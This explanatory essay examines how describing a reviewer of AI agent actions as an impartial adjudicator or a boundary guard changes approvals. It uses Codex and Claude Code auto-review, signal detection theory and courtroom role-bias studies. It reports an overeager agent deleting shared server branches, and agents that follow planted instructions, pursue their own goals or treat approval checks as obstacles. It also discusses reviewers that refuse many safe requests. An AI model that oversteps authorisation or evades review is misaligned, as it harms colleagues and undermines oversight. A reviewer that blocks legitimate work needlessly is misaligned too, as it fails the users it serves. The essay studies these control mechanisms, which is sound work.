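# How the framing of an overseer's role changes approval of AI actions

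## What is a reviewer of AI actions asked to decide, and what is role framing?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions can do damage that is hard to undo, so developers commonly make the agent ask for approval before taking them. The reviewer is the person or second AI model that approves or refuses the request. Role framing is how the developer describes the reviewer's job to the reviewer. The developer can describe it as the job of an adjudicator, who weighs each request fairly on its merits and favours neither side, or of a guard, who protects a boundary and lets nothing through until the evidence shows it to be safe. Few people have directly tested whether the two would give the same answer to the same request under the same rules.

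### How an approval request arises

Coding agents show the process most clearly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. On the usual settings, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands inside the folder it is working in, without network access. It must ask before changing a file elsewhere or using the internet.

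By default, that request goes to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative in which a separate agent receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, decides whether to approve the action, and gives a reason. The action runs if the agent approves it; otherwise Codex gets the reason and is told to find a materially safer route or to stop and ask the user. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry too. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and the rules about when to ask for approval stay the same.

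Most actions never reach a reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The AI reviewer checked the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped and asked in the other 3.

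The reviewer may also be a security team, which can judge requests itself or write the policy that an AI reviewer applies. The meaning of an approval depends on who gives it. A user can authorise an action by approving it, whereas a security officer or an AI reviewer has to work out what the user already authorised.

### One request, two reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case that shows how hard this can be, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, where someone works on a change before merging it into the main version. Branches can exist on a programmer's own machine and, separately, on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command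 to delete those.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it misjudges how far the damage could spread, it follows instructions someone has planted in material it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. The branch deletion fits the first two reasons. It involves no malice and looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far.

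An adjudicator would probably start with the user's words. The user wanted old branches gone, the server holds old branches, and the agent selected them by a pattern instead of deleting everything. But the user never mentioned the server, colleagues may still need some of that work, and a deletion is hard to reverse. The adjudicator weighs these considerations against each other. A programmer who complains about old branches may well mean the ones on the server, so approval is one reasonable outcome.

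A guard would first consider what the agent would delete from the server. Nothing in the conversation establishes that the user meant the shared copies, or that the selected branches contain no unfinished work. The agent's reading is plausible, but that would not reassure the guard much, because the reading could be wrong and the branches would be gone. So the guard would deny the action, and the agent would have to come back with a list of the branches or a clearer instruction from the user. Anthropic gives similar reasons for blocking the action: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user "may have only meant to delete local branches".

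With different facts, the two reviewers would agree. Both would approve if the user had named four finished branches on the server and asked for their deletion, and both would deny if the agent had proposed to wipe the entire project. Framing can change the decision in cases between these, where the evidence leaves real doubt. These are only the decisions that follow from the two instructions. A real reviewer might ignore its instruction, or might already have been acting like a guard before receiving it.

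### The three components of role framing

The "adjudicator" and "guard" roles each combine a question for the reviewer to answer, a default for when the reviewer is unsure, and a party or an error for the reviewer to care about. A developer could set any of these without changing the others.

Asking a reviewer "Is this justified?" prompts a search for reasons on both sides, while asking "is this shown to be safe?" directs attention to gaps in the evidence. Prompts in actual use also ask different questions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests ways of presenting approval requests, gives its AI approvers the instruction "Approve only if the action is what the user asked for." *Safety Sentry* (2026), on routing an agent's proposed actions to execution, refusal or a human, includes a prompt for a "safety reviewer" that may let an action run only when it is "safe as-is" and nothing the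 reviewer needs to know is missing. The answers to these questions can differ. Deleting the server's branches could be exactly what the user asked for and still destroy a colleague's work, while deleting an empty test branch would be safe even if nobody had asked for it.

The default under doubt is what the reviewer does when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's AI reviewer works in two passes, and the quick first pass ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The second pass reviews only what the first flagged, using the same input but a different closing instruction. Because that instruction also asks for careful reasoning, comparing the two passes does not isolate the effect of changing the default.

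A strict default blocks more legitimate work when doubt arises more often. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an automatic monitor with three verdicts: allowed, violation, and unknown. The monitor returns "unknown" when the record of earlier steps is incomplete, and their gate blocks both unknowns and violations. With a complete record, the two agents they tested still finished 83% and 88% of legitimate runs. When part of the record was missing, completion fell to 77%.

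Role framing can also specify whom to protect or which error to avoid. A reviewer told to look after the colleagues whose work is on the server would see the deletion as reckless, while the same reviewer told to keep the user's work moving would see a denial as officious. A prompt can also warn against letting something dangerous through or against blocking something harmless. Trębacz and colleagues combine these concerns by asking their reviewer to stop serious harm to the user or the organisation, yet approve nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requested.

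Prompts usually combine the components. The sentence from *Approve What, Exactly?* has the reviewer judge what the user wanted, as an adjudicator would, but its "only if" puts the burden of proof on approval, as a guard would. The *Safety Sentry* prompt includes a concern, a question and a default within a few lines. It also lets the reviewer ask the human, which settles much of the doubt that would otherwise be left to the default.

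If reviewers approved fewer actions under a guard's prompt, we could not tell from the drop alone which part of the prompt caused it. The default, an instruction to deny when in doubt, is the most likely cause and the least interesting one, because a reviewer who denies more after receiving that instruction is just following it. It would be more surprising if the title of judge or guard alone changed decisions while the question and the default stayed the same.

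### What role framing leaves out

Written rules can decide a case however the reviewer's role is framed. In the rules that Anthropic supplies to its AI reviewer, some prohibitions hold whatever the user says, and others are lifted when the user has specifically described the action. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also lists a default rule against deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. On a plain reading, this rule covers branches on the server, so even a fair-minded adjudicator who applied it would have to deny the deletion of a branch that met those conditions. An experiment that gave the rule only to reviewers framed as guards would therefore test the effect of the rule rather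 than the effect of the role.

Incentives are also a separate matter. Every denial immediately delays a user who is waiting for a task to finish, while a security officer is more likely to hear about the approvals that went wrong. Trębacz and colleagues justify a separate reviewer partly because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

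*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but fatigue may explain some of those approvals, so the figure is weak evidence of how users understand their role as reviewers.

The information on display may matter more than any of these. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on malicious requests, with each person using one of four displays. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With the fullest display, which restated the user's original restriction and spelled out the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, the figure was 24.2%. Most of the drop came from supplying the facts,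 since a plain chronological log of the same facts lowered unsafe approvals to 32.5%. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The role was the same across all four displays, so a study that gave guards a better display than adjudicators could find that guards approved far fewer requests even if the framing had no effect.

The same problem would undermine a comparison between commercial products. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and command results from the AI reviewer, partly so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. OpenAI's reviewer typically gets the agent's visible updates and the relevant results.

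Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Of these influences, displays supply knowledge, tedium or overload wears down self-control, and role framing acts mainly on intentions. Framing can do so only if somebody states the role, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the roles involved in oversight often remain unclear. Both papers treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, so their idea of an overseer leans towards the guard. But the most demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe also reduces the risks that human intervention itself introduces.

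### False approvals and false refusals

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through an action the reviewer should have denied, and a false refusal stops one the reviewer should have approved. When engineers count a denial as the positive result, as Anthropic's do, a false approval is a false negative and a false refusal is a false positive.

Wrong approvals and wrong denials harm different people. If the reviewer wrongly approves the branch deletion, the harm falls mostly on colleagues who took no part in the conversation and may find out weeks later. If the reviewer wrongly denies it, the user is inconvenienced immediately, but usually not much. The agent asks which branches the user meant, or finds another route, which happened after more than half of denials in Trębacz and colleagues' count.

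Small inconveniences add up, though, and according to the same source, frequent requests for approval drive users to switch off the sandbox or write very broad exceptions. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". A reviewer who refuses too much can therefore end up seeing fewer actions, and dangerous ones then run without review.

"Should have" can also be read in two ways. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counts an action beyond the original request as overreach even if the user approves it when asked. By that standard, a user who sees the list of server branches and clicks "approve" has made a false approval, but one could equally argue that the click authorised the deletion. Researchers studying framing can use either standard, as long as they fix it before the reviewers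 start.

Both false approvals and false denials have to be counted, because a reviewer who denies everything never makes a false approval. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer tells dangerous requests from safe ones (d′) and how strict the reviewer is (c). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these measures to AI models that refuse or answer users' requests, and finds that system prompts affect how strict the models are more than how well they tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

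The question is whether two groups of reviewers would approve different shares of AI actions if they had the same requests, written rules, evidence, incentives and workload, and only the description of their role differed. If so, does the group that approves less reject mainly dangerous requests, or safe and dangerous ones alike?

Studies of agent approval have mostly varied something other than the reviewer's role. Hossain and colleagues varied the display, and Yan varied the whole permission system. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from courts, parole boards, content moderators and security reviewers, who have worked under contrasting instructions for much longer, although none of them does quite the same job as someone approving an agent's next command.

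## How can a stricter reviewer be told from a better one?

Suppose a company tells some reviewers to weigh each request fairly and others to guard a boundary, and the guards deny four times as many requests. The guards may have noticed dangers that the other reviewers missed, or they may have noticed the same things and needed less evidence to deny a request. The number of denials is consistent with either explanation. Signal detection theory can distinguish between them if someone knows which requests were dangerous. Engineers and statisticians developed the theory in the early 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to almost any yes-or-no judgement based on uncertain evidence.

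### Hits, false alarms and two measures

Denial again counts as the positive response, so denying a dangerous request is a hit and denying a safe one is a false alarm, or false refusal. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous requests the reviewer denies, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests the reviewer denies. The reviewer falsely approves the remaining 1 − H of dangerous requests.

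Each request gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression of danger. Dangerous requests tend to give stronger impressions than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. A command to delete branches on a shared server can look alarming when it is only routine tidying, and a one-line change to a settings file can expose a password without looking dangerous. The reviewer sets a threshold and denies any request that gives a stronger impression than that. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard version of this model, in which the strengths of the impressions from each group form a bell curve and the two curves have the same width.

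The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is −1. The two measures are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell dangerous requests from safe ones. With a d′ of 2, a reviewer shown one of each side by side would pick out the dangerous one 92% of the time. The second, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the reviewer's threshold. At 0 the reviewer leans neither way, and a negative c means that the reviewer denies on weaker evidence. Researchers usually call such a reviewer "liberal", meaning liberal with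 the positive response (here, denial), so in most of this literature the guard would be called liberal and the adjudicator conservative.

A hypothetical adjudicator denies 69% of dangerous requests and 6.7% of safe ones. The z values of these rates are 0.5 and −1.5, which give a d′ of 2 and a c of +0.5. A hypothetical guard denies 93% of dangerous requests and 31% of safe ones. Its z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so its d′ is also 2, but its c is −0.5. The guard catches far more dangerous requests but is no better at telling them from safe ones.

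With a d′ of 2, both reviewers would be fairly capable. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) reproduces a list of d′ values for familiar tests, including 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Most of the common tests fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare.

### Along the curve, or on to a better one

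Plotting H against FA on a square graph puts the adjudicator near the left edge, about two thirds of the way up, and the guard further right and higher. If either of them tried every possible threshold, the points would trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer denies nothing, to the top right, where the reviewer denies everything. This curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A reviewer who guesses stays on the diagonal, and a more discriminating reviewer has a curve that bows closer to the top left corner.

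Framing could therefore move the reviewer along the same curve, as in the invented example, or onto a higher one. A reviewer on a higher curve, with a d′ of 3 and a c of 0, would deny 93% of dangerous requests, as the guard does, but only 6.7% of safe ones, as the adjudicator does.

There is some reason to expect that telling a reviewer what to do when in doubt will move the reviewer along the same curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains how an experimenter can trace one person's curve in a memory test by giving a different instruction for each list of faces, such as to call a face new only when sure that it is new. "Approve only if you are sure it is safe" has the same form. Changing the question the reviewer has to answer could instead raise d′. A reviewer who has to say whether anyone else relies on those branches may go and look, and would then have evidence that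 the adjudicator never collected.

A second look can also raise d′. Radiologists once disagreed over the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, they were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a higher one, much like the two passes of Anthropic's AI reviewer. If the guard passed every denial to an adjudicator who judged it independently, and only requests that both denied stayed blocked, the pair would deny about 65% of dangerous requests and 2% of safe ones, for a d′ of 2.4. If the second look merely repeated the first impression, the pair's rates would be the same as the adjudicator's alone.

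The displays that Hossain and colleagues tested on volunteers seem to have made people both better and stricter reviewers. Calculated from the approval rates in their paper, d′ was about 1.3 for people who saw a short description of the action and 1.8 for people who saw the fullest display, while c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. These figures are rough because they pool people who may have had different thresholds. Whether role framing can also make reviewers better, or only stricter, is still an open question.

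### Ten thousand requests

When dangerous requests are rare, percentages make the guard's performance look better than it is. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, so 10,000 requests contain 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 safe ones.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Dangerous requests denied | Safe requests denied | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator | 2 | +0.5 | 69 | 661 | 92.7% |
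| Guard | 2 | −0.5 | 93 | 3,055 | 68.5% |
| More discriminating reviewer | 3 | 0 | 93 | 661 | 92.5% |

Replacing the adjudicator with the guard stops about 24 more dangerous requests and refuses about 2,400 more safe ones. That is roughly 99 more safe requests refused for each additional dangerous one stopped, because the change raises both refusal rates by 24 percentage points and there are 99 safe requests for every dangerous one. The guard looks even worse to users, since only 3% of its denials are correct.

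Accepting 99 false refusals may still be worthwhile. If the user needs half a minute to clarify what they meant after each one, the refusals take about 50 minutes in total, which is little time if the alternative is losing a month of a colleague's work. The tradeoff is poor if each refusal stalls an overnight job until morning and the typical dangerous request would only have overwritten a file with a recent backup.

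### Where the threshold should be

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the prevalence, the share of requests that are dangerous. Before the reviewer looks at a request, the odds that it is dangerous are p to 1 − p, or 1 to 99 in the example. Looking at it changes those odds. If dangerous requests look like this one five times as often as safe requests do, the odds rise fivefold, and that multiplier is the likelihood ratio. Denial is the cheaper choice when the new odds, multiplied by the cost of a false approval, exceed the cost of a false refusal. Rearranged, the rule is to deny when

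likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of false refusal / cost of false approval)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Here each cost is the full difference between deciding a case wrongly and rightly.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a reviewer's behaviour how bad a false approval would have to be, relative to a false refusal, to justify it. When the two bell curves have the same width, the natural logarithm of β, the likelihood ratio at the reviewer's threshold, is d′ multiplied by c. For the adjudicator that is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so β is about 2.7, and for the guard it is −1, so β is about 0.37. With 99 safe requests to each dangerous one, the adjudicator's threshold is the best one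 if a false approval is 99 / 2.7, or about 36, times as bad as a false refusal. The guard's is the best one if a false approval is about 269 times as bad.

Both figures are marginal rates. If the adjudicator gradually becomes stricter, stopping one more dangerous request means refusing 36 more safe ones at first, and 269 more by the time the threshold reaches the guard's. The 99 in the worked example is the average over the whole move. A company that thought a false approval 99 times as bad as a false refusal would do equally well with either reviewer, and better with one whose c was 0.

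Neither framing is correct in itself. If 10% of requests were dangerous, the same two reviewers would be right for cost ratios of about 3 and 24, so a prompt that suits an agent reading strangers' emails could be badly wrong for one that reformats spreadsheets. The best threshold also depends on the reviewer's ability, which users of signal detection theory often overlook, according to *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014). If three reviewers all accept the guard's ratio of 269, one with a d′ of 1 should refuse 69% of safe requests, one with a d′ of 2 should refuse 31%, and one with a d′ of 3 should refuse 12%. A lower c is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer cares more about safety, because it may be a sensible response to being less able to tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

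Scurich and colleagues call the trade-off between the two errors a value judgement and observe that officials in aviation security make it implicitly. Role framing also lets developers leave the judgement implicit, since a developer who writes "you are a guard" never has to state that a false approval is 269 times as bad as a false refusal. Setting an acceptable error rate instead still implies such a ratio. With a d′ of 2, stopping 99% of dangerous requests means refusing 63% of safe ones. If 1% of requests are dangerous, that policy is right only if a false approval is about 1,400 times as bad as a false refusal.

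### Why an approval rate is not enough

The last column of the table shows that an approval rate can be badly misleading. The guard approves far fewer requests than the adjudicator but is no better at telling which ones should be approved. The reviewer with a d′ of 3 is better than both, yet approves almost exactly as many requests as the adjudicator because the improvement amounts to 24 requests in 10,000.

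A very high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. If 1% of permission prompts were dangerous, a user with a d′ of 2 who approved 93% of all prompts would stop about 68 of every 100 dangerous actions, while a user who denied 7% of prompts at random would stop 7.

Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is also unreliable. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Even when safe and dangerous actions are equally common, accuracy depends on strictness as well as ability. Wixted describes two people who score 84% and 74% on the same memory test even though they have the same ability, measured as a d′ of 2.

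In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, and the experiment varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checks. As the assistant's account grew longer, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, mainly because they became stricter and rejected more good recommendations. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad changed little, with d′ staying between about 2.3 and 2.7, while c dropped from −0.94 to about −1.6. The task differs considerably from approving an agent's command, since the reviewers were judging advice and always had the relevant evidence in view.

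Chen and colleagues also estimate that, when good and bad recommendations are equally common, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. That figure is uncertain because the reviewers missed only 1.4% of errors to begin with, or about four out of 285. The direction of the change in c is much more certain, since false alarms rose from 39% to 60%.

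Comparing framings therefore requires both H and FA for each group. Even then, whether two pairs of rates lie on the same curve depends on the shape the researcher assumes for it.

### When the bell curves have different widths

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of danger vary as much among dangerous requests as among safe ones, which is often false. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) plotted measured ROC curves on z scales, where equal variation would give a line with a slope of 1. He found straight lines, but their slopes varied.

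The assumption fails for airport X-rays. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 security officers judge bags once as they normally would and once with an instruction to call a bag suspicious more readily. Under the stricter instruction d′ fell, as though the officers had become worse at the job. A related measure, d_a, which allows the curves for harmless bags and bags with prohibited items to have different widths, stayed constant when the researchers set the slope at 0.6. Prohibited items probably vary more in how obvious they are than harmless bags do. Dangerous agent actions, which range from wiping a disk to changing one permission, could easily follow the same pattern.

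The worked example changes considerably if the adjudicator stays the same but the slope is 0.6. When this reviewer becomes strict enough to refuse 31% of safe requests, it refuses only 86% of dangerous ones, instead of 93%. The stricter reviewer now stops 17 more dangerous requests, and refuses about 140 more safe ones for each of them. The usual formula would also show d′ falling from 2 to 1.6, so a researcher could report that guard framing had damaged the reviewer's judgement when it had only moved the threshold.

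One pair of rates is not enough to estimate the slope, but researchers can estimate it by also asking reviewers how confident they are. Each boundary between confidence levels acts as a threshold, so a six-point scale gives five points on the curve. People can rate their confidence well enough for this, but some models may not be able to. One model that Chen and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 95 when it correctly accepted it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that prompts mostly shift c, but its curves come from the equal-width formula, not from measured thresholds.

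d′ is harder to measure in small tests. If a guard denies every dangerous request, H is 100% and its z value is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of dangerous and safe requests, but d′ then depends on the size of the test. At the same FA, a perfect record on 250 dangerous requests gives a d′ about 0.8 higher than a perfect record on 25. Experimenters can collect enough dangerous requests by making them common, but people tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, so the results may not carry over to ordinary work, where threats are rarer.

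Someone also has to decide which requests count as dangerous, and that decision can favour one framing before the test begins. A researcher who labels the branch deletion dangerous because the user never mentioned the server is reasoning as a guard would, and will probably find that guards are more accurate.

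## What happens when people are assigned a role before they judge?

Psychologists have often tested how a role affects judgement by giving people the same case file and assigning them to different sides. Most of these experiments use legal disputes and partisan roles, such as prosecutor and defence counsel, so they don't closely match the situation of an adjudicator or a guard reviewing an agent's command. But they vary the role while holding the facts and rules constant.

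An assigned role could change a reviewer's decision in three ways. It could shift the threshold for denial, so that the reviewer sees the same danger in the branch deletion but needs less evidence to deny it. It could make the search for evidence one-sided, so that the reviewer checks whether colleagues use the branches but not whether the user mentioned the server earlier. Or it could change how the reviewer interprets the same evidence, so that "clean up old branches" seems like a clear instruction to one reviewer and a vague one to another.

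A role's effect on accuracy depends on how it changes judgment. If it only shifts the overseer's threshold for approval, they can still tell good actions from bad ones as well as before. If it distorts how they read the evidence, they will probably get worse at this. If it makes their search for evidence one-sided, they could get worse or better, since a guard may look where an adjudicator would not and learn more.

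### Experts who thought one side had hired them

In American trials over whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences end, the prosecution's experts tend to give offenders higher risk scores than the defence's do. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish two explanations. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, or experts may come to lean towards whoever hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Researchers cannot separate the two using court records, because lawyers choose their experts deliberately.

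Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the effect of being assigned a side from the effect of experts' existing attitudes. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They assigned the sides at random, so experts with harsh or lenient attitudes should have been spread evenly between the two groups, and a systematic difference in scores would have to come from the assignment.

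According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts trained on two standard instruments and returned three weeks later to meet a lawyer for 15 minutes. When posing as defence counsel, he said that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". When posing as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office took to trial were a select and more dangerous group. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), a blog account of the experiment, adds that he hinted at future work in both roles.

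The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. Experts using the PCL-R decide such things as whether a person is glib or superficially charming, while the Static-99R is scored mostly from facts such as age and earlier convictions. On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's, on a scale that runs to 40. Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and the difference was statistically significant on only one of four files.

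The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85, which is unrelated to d′). If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

One widely repeated result makes the effect of allegiance look bigger than it was. In 29% of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points above the defence's expert, and Pacific Standard compares this with the 3% or less expected from normal variation. But experts on the same side also disagreed a great deal. On one file, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34. With bell-shaped scores and an average gap of three points between the sides, a rate of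 29% implies that about 13% of pairings would have differed that much in that direction without any allegiance. So allegiance roughly doubled the rate, which is still a large effect for a 15-minute conversation.

Some experts were not swayed by their assigned role. The researchers looked for traits that distinguished them from those who were, and found none. The experts' own opinions didn't help, because they tended to think that people unlike them were more vulnerable. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected beginners.

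In the experiment, the lawyer argued for his side and held out the prospect of more paid work, so we can't separate the effect of the role from the effects of his argument and the incentive. There was also no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored higher than they otherwise would have, the defence's scored lower, or both. The scores alone also don't show how the difference arose, because an expert who awards a point for glibness on thin evidence reaches the same total as one who finds the same interview notes more damning.

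### Reading the same evidence differently

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, investigated how an assigned role affects judgement. They asked 149 students to imagine being an intern for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of an employee accused of stealing €5,200 from a safe. Everyone read the same evidence and the same instruction that a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, then spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading for their side. After their role ended, the students had to predict how real judges had decided the case, and earned €5 if they were right.

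A conviction was predicted by 64% of the students who had worked for the prosecution and 50% of those who had worked for the defence. In a second experiment, with 92 students and a higher reward of €100 paid to one participant in ten, the figures were 56% and 40%. The gap was wider when these students gave their own verdicts, at 54% and 31%. Neither result on predictions is strong alone, and the second is not significant at the usual level even on a lenient one-sided test. When the two experiments are pooled, the predictions are 61% and 47%, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time.

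To find the cause, Engel and Glöckner had the students rate how convincing each type of evidence was, first in unrelated everyday stories and again after the case, on a scale from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, former prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence of innocence by 125 points on average and barely changed their ratings of the evidence of guilt. Defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence of guilt by 55 points. The role worked mainly by making people discount evidence against their side. Once the researchers accounted for these changes in ratings, the role had no remaining effect on predictions.

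This is good support for the idea that the students read the evidence differently. However, they re-rated it after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the answer they had already given.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and asked them to settle a $100,000 lawsuit. Some pairs learned which sides they were on before reading. Others learned their sides only after reading the testimony and estimating what a judge would award. Both groups had the same reasons to want a good settlement, but only the first could read the testimony as partisans. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

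The finding has partly held up. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their role before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the hypothesis of an effect against the hypothesis of no effect, now favoured no effect. They still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. Their data also suggest that any effect came entirely from changes in how much weight people gave to each side's legal arguments.

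Reviewers of AI agents almost always learn their role before they see the request. If a role affects how reviewers interpret what they read, developers are assigning it when it can have the most effect.

### Looking for different evidence

Engel and Glöckner found hardly any difference in what students assigned as prosecution and defence interns looked up. The two groups reopened the incriminating pages about equally often, and the small differences in their searches did not explain their predictions. But the students had to read every piece of evidence before they began, so they could not have missed much by searching one-sidedly.

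Experts have more freedom when they choose what to emphasise. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old for either the prosecution or the defence. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the hiring side influenced which points the experts planned to raise only when the interview was reasonably sound, which is nearly the opposite of what the title suggests. When the police had asked plainly leading questions, experts on both sides concentrated on the flaws. The hiring side did not significantly affect how accurate the experts thought the child was or how good they thought the interview was.

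In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess an allegation of child abuse for the defence, for the lawyer representing the alleged victim, or for the court. They report a similar split, in which the assigned role significantly affected which evidence people called most important but not how credible they rated the allegation. The contrast is weak, however, because the role accounted for about 3.9% of the variation in the evidence people chose and 3.6% of the variation in their ratings, and the two results fell just on either side of the conventional threshold for significance.

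A role can have a larger effect when the judge also gathers the evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people questioned suspects about a staged theft of $100. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and told others 20%. Those who expected guilt were more likely to judge suspects guilty. Outsiders who later listened to recordings judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, the interrogators' expectations changed the evidence, because the suspects sounded more defensive.

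This experiment resembles a guard's situation more closely than the courtroom studies do, because a guard's job implies that some of the people at the gate are dangerous. It also suggests a risk in letting reviewers question an agent. Interrogators said they had pressed innocent suspects the hardest, presumably because those suspects kept denying the theft.

### Requiring more or less evidence

The clearest evidence that people's aims can shift their threshold for saying "yes" comes from a memory test. In *Regulatory Focus and Strategic Inclinations*, Crowe and Higgins (1997) told some participants that doing well would earn them a task they liked, and others that avoiding a poor performance would spare them a task they disliked. Regulatory focus theory calls the first aim a promotion focus, on achieving gains, and the second a prevention focus, on avoiding losses. All participants then said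 whether they had seen particular items before. Those with a promotion focus leaned towards "yes" and those with a prevention focus leaned towards "no".

A guard, whose job is prevention, won't necessarily deny more requests. In the memory test, "no" was the cautious answer because it avoided claiming to remember something that had never appeared. For a reviewer, the cautious answer is "no" if the question is "May this action go ahead?" but "yes" if it is "Is this action dangerous?" A prevention focus predicts more denials only if the reviewer sees a false approval as the loss to avoid. A reviewer who mainly worries about wasting the user's time could have an equally strong prevention focus and approve nearly everything.

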